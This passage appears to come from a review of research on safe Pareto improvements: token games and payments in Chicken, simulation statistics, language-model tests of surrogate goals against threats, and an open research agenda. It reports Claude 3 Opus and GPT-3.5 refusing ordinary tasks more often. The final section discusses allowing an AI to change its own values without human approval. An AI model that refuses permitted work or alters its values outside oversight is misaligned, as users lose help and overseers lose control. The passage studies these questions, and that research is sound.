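| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes and Row pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes and Row pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes and Row pays it 4 |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which leaves a payoff of 5 unchanged and raises every lower payoff. In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, the average payoff rises from about 2.67 to about 3.83.

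Payments can help even when the players have no unused action like conceding. Suppose Column cannot concede, and Row gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while Column swerves. A token game can then leave Column's payoffs unchanged and turn each of Row's payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2, which is higher unless v is already 6.

Burning money can help because a token game has to preserve the structure of the original. The players may need an outcome that gives Column too much in order to raise Row's payoff by the right amount, and Column can then burn the excess. But if a two-player game has no ordinary token-game improvement, burning money cannot make both players better off.

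A third method brings in an outside bettor. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, the players' payoffs total −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. The players sell the bettor a contract that pays 24 if both choose to dare in the token game. They promise to avoid the real crash in that case, so their payoffs still total 6. They pay the bettor 24 and make transfers between themselves so that each ends up with −9. Their incentives in the token game are therefore the same as in the original.

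If the bettor thinks each player will dare one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, each player receives about 0.33 whatever happens. This is insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out when things go badly. The players must not learn the price before they play, since it could reveal how likely the bettor thinks a crash is. The bettor must also be unable to influence their choices.

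To see how often improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with random payoffs between 0 and 1. The table shows the share of all these games in which each method worked:

| Method | Some player can gain | Both players can gain | Both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
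| New utility functions for delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| New utility functions, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Token game with burned money | 10.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 8.4% |

Token games with payments worked far more often than the other methods, but in 71% of the games where they worked, only one player could gain. The other player would lose nothing by agreeing, but would have no particular reason to agree. Payments also gave the players more to argue about, whereas when both could gain from new utility functions without payments, they nearly always preferred the same change.

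Real disputes do not have random payoffs, so these percentages are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often any of them would work in practice.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

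A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary threat, without changing its behaviour in other ways. The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples so that it would respond to money-burning threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
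- **Three steps.** They asked the model whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, they had the model rewrite it as an ordinary threat. They then asked for a response to the rewritten text in a new conversation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** They used the same procedure but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

The separate conversation matters because the model never sees the original threat when it decides whether to give in. It therefore cannot refuse on the grounds that burning money would not harm its user.

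To measure accuracy, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and estimated the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step method was slightly less accurate, and prompting was much less accurate. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

The methods differed more in their side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices here by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Prompting changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the model could reason first, and by more than 10 when it could not. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because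 Claude refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no effect on ability, so the researchers favour the three-step method overall.

They tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far less capable than current models. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. That model also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. A current model might follow a simple prompt accurately, but it might also be more likely to notice that a threat is harmless and refuse to give in.

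The researchers had to write detailed instructions even for the models' ordinary behaviour, to get varied but sensible responses that they could compare. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

The tests covered only the second of the three conditions, equal response. The scenarios specified which threat the agent faced, so nobody had to persuade a threatener to burn money instead of doing harm. A real threatener would also need evidence that the principal had not secretly removed the translation step.

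Translation is harder in more complicated situations. If Alice threatens to run damaging advertisements, Bob's agent might respond with positive ones, but if she threatens to burn money, the equivalent response is unclear. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

### Open questions

The Center on Long-Term Risk has published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use them by default, but worries that early decisions by AI systems or their developers could rule these improvements out.

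Suppose two AI systems agree to settle any failed talks with a simulated war instead of a real one. Each may then demand more from the start, because failure has become less harmful. What an agent must do to reassure the other side that it won't is an open question. The agenda considers two standards. The first requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the agreement. The second requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

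An agent can meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% because it expects the other side to join, and keep that demand even if they refuse. If it had known they would refuse, it might have demanded only 50%. Researchers have not settled whether the second standard is necessary.

When a developer adds a surrogate goal can affect how much the agent demands in negotiations. An agent that already has the goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. A developer who sets the demands first, planning to add the goal later, knows that failed talks will do little real harm and may ask for too much.

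The agenda also questions some assumptions behind the result of DiGiovanni and colleagues. In practice, one side may commit first in order to influence the other. Also, to check that an agent has not become more aggressive, the other side may need to know how the agent would have behaved without the agreement. The Center wants to know whether a surrogate goal could avoid this problem, since the other side might need to verify only that the agent has the goal and the authority to act on it.

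A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. Suppose it forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war with another AI system killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. The exception would be safe only if the system could reliably tell a surrogate goal from other changes to its values, but the Center reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.
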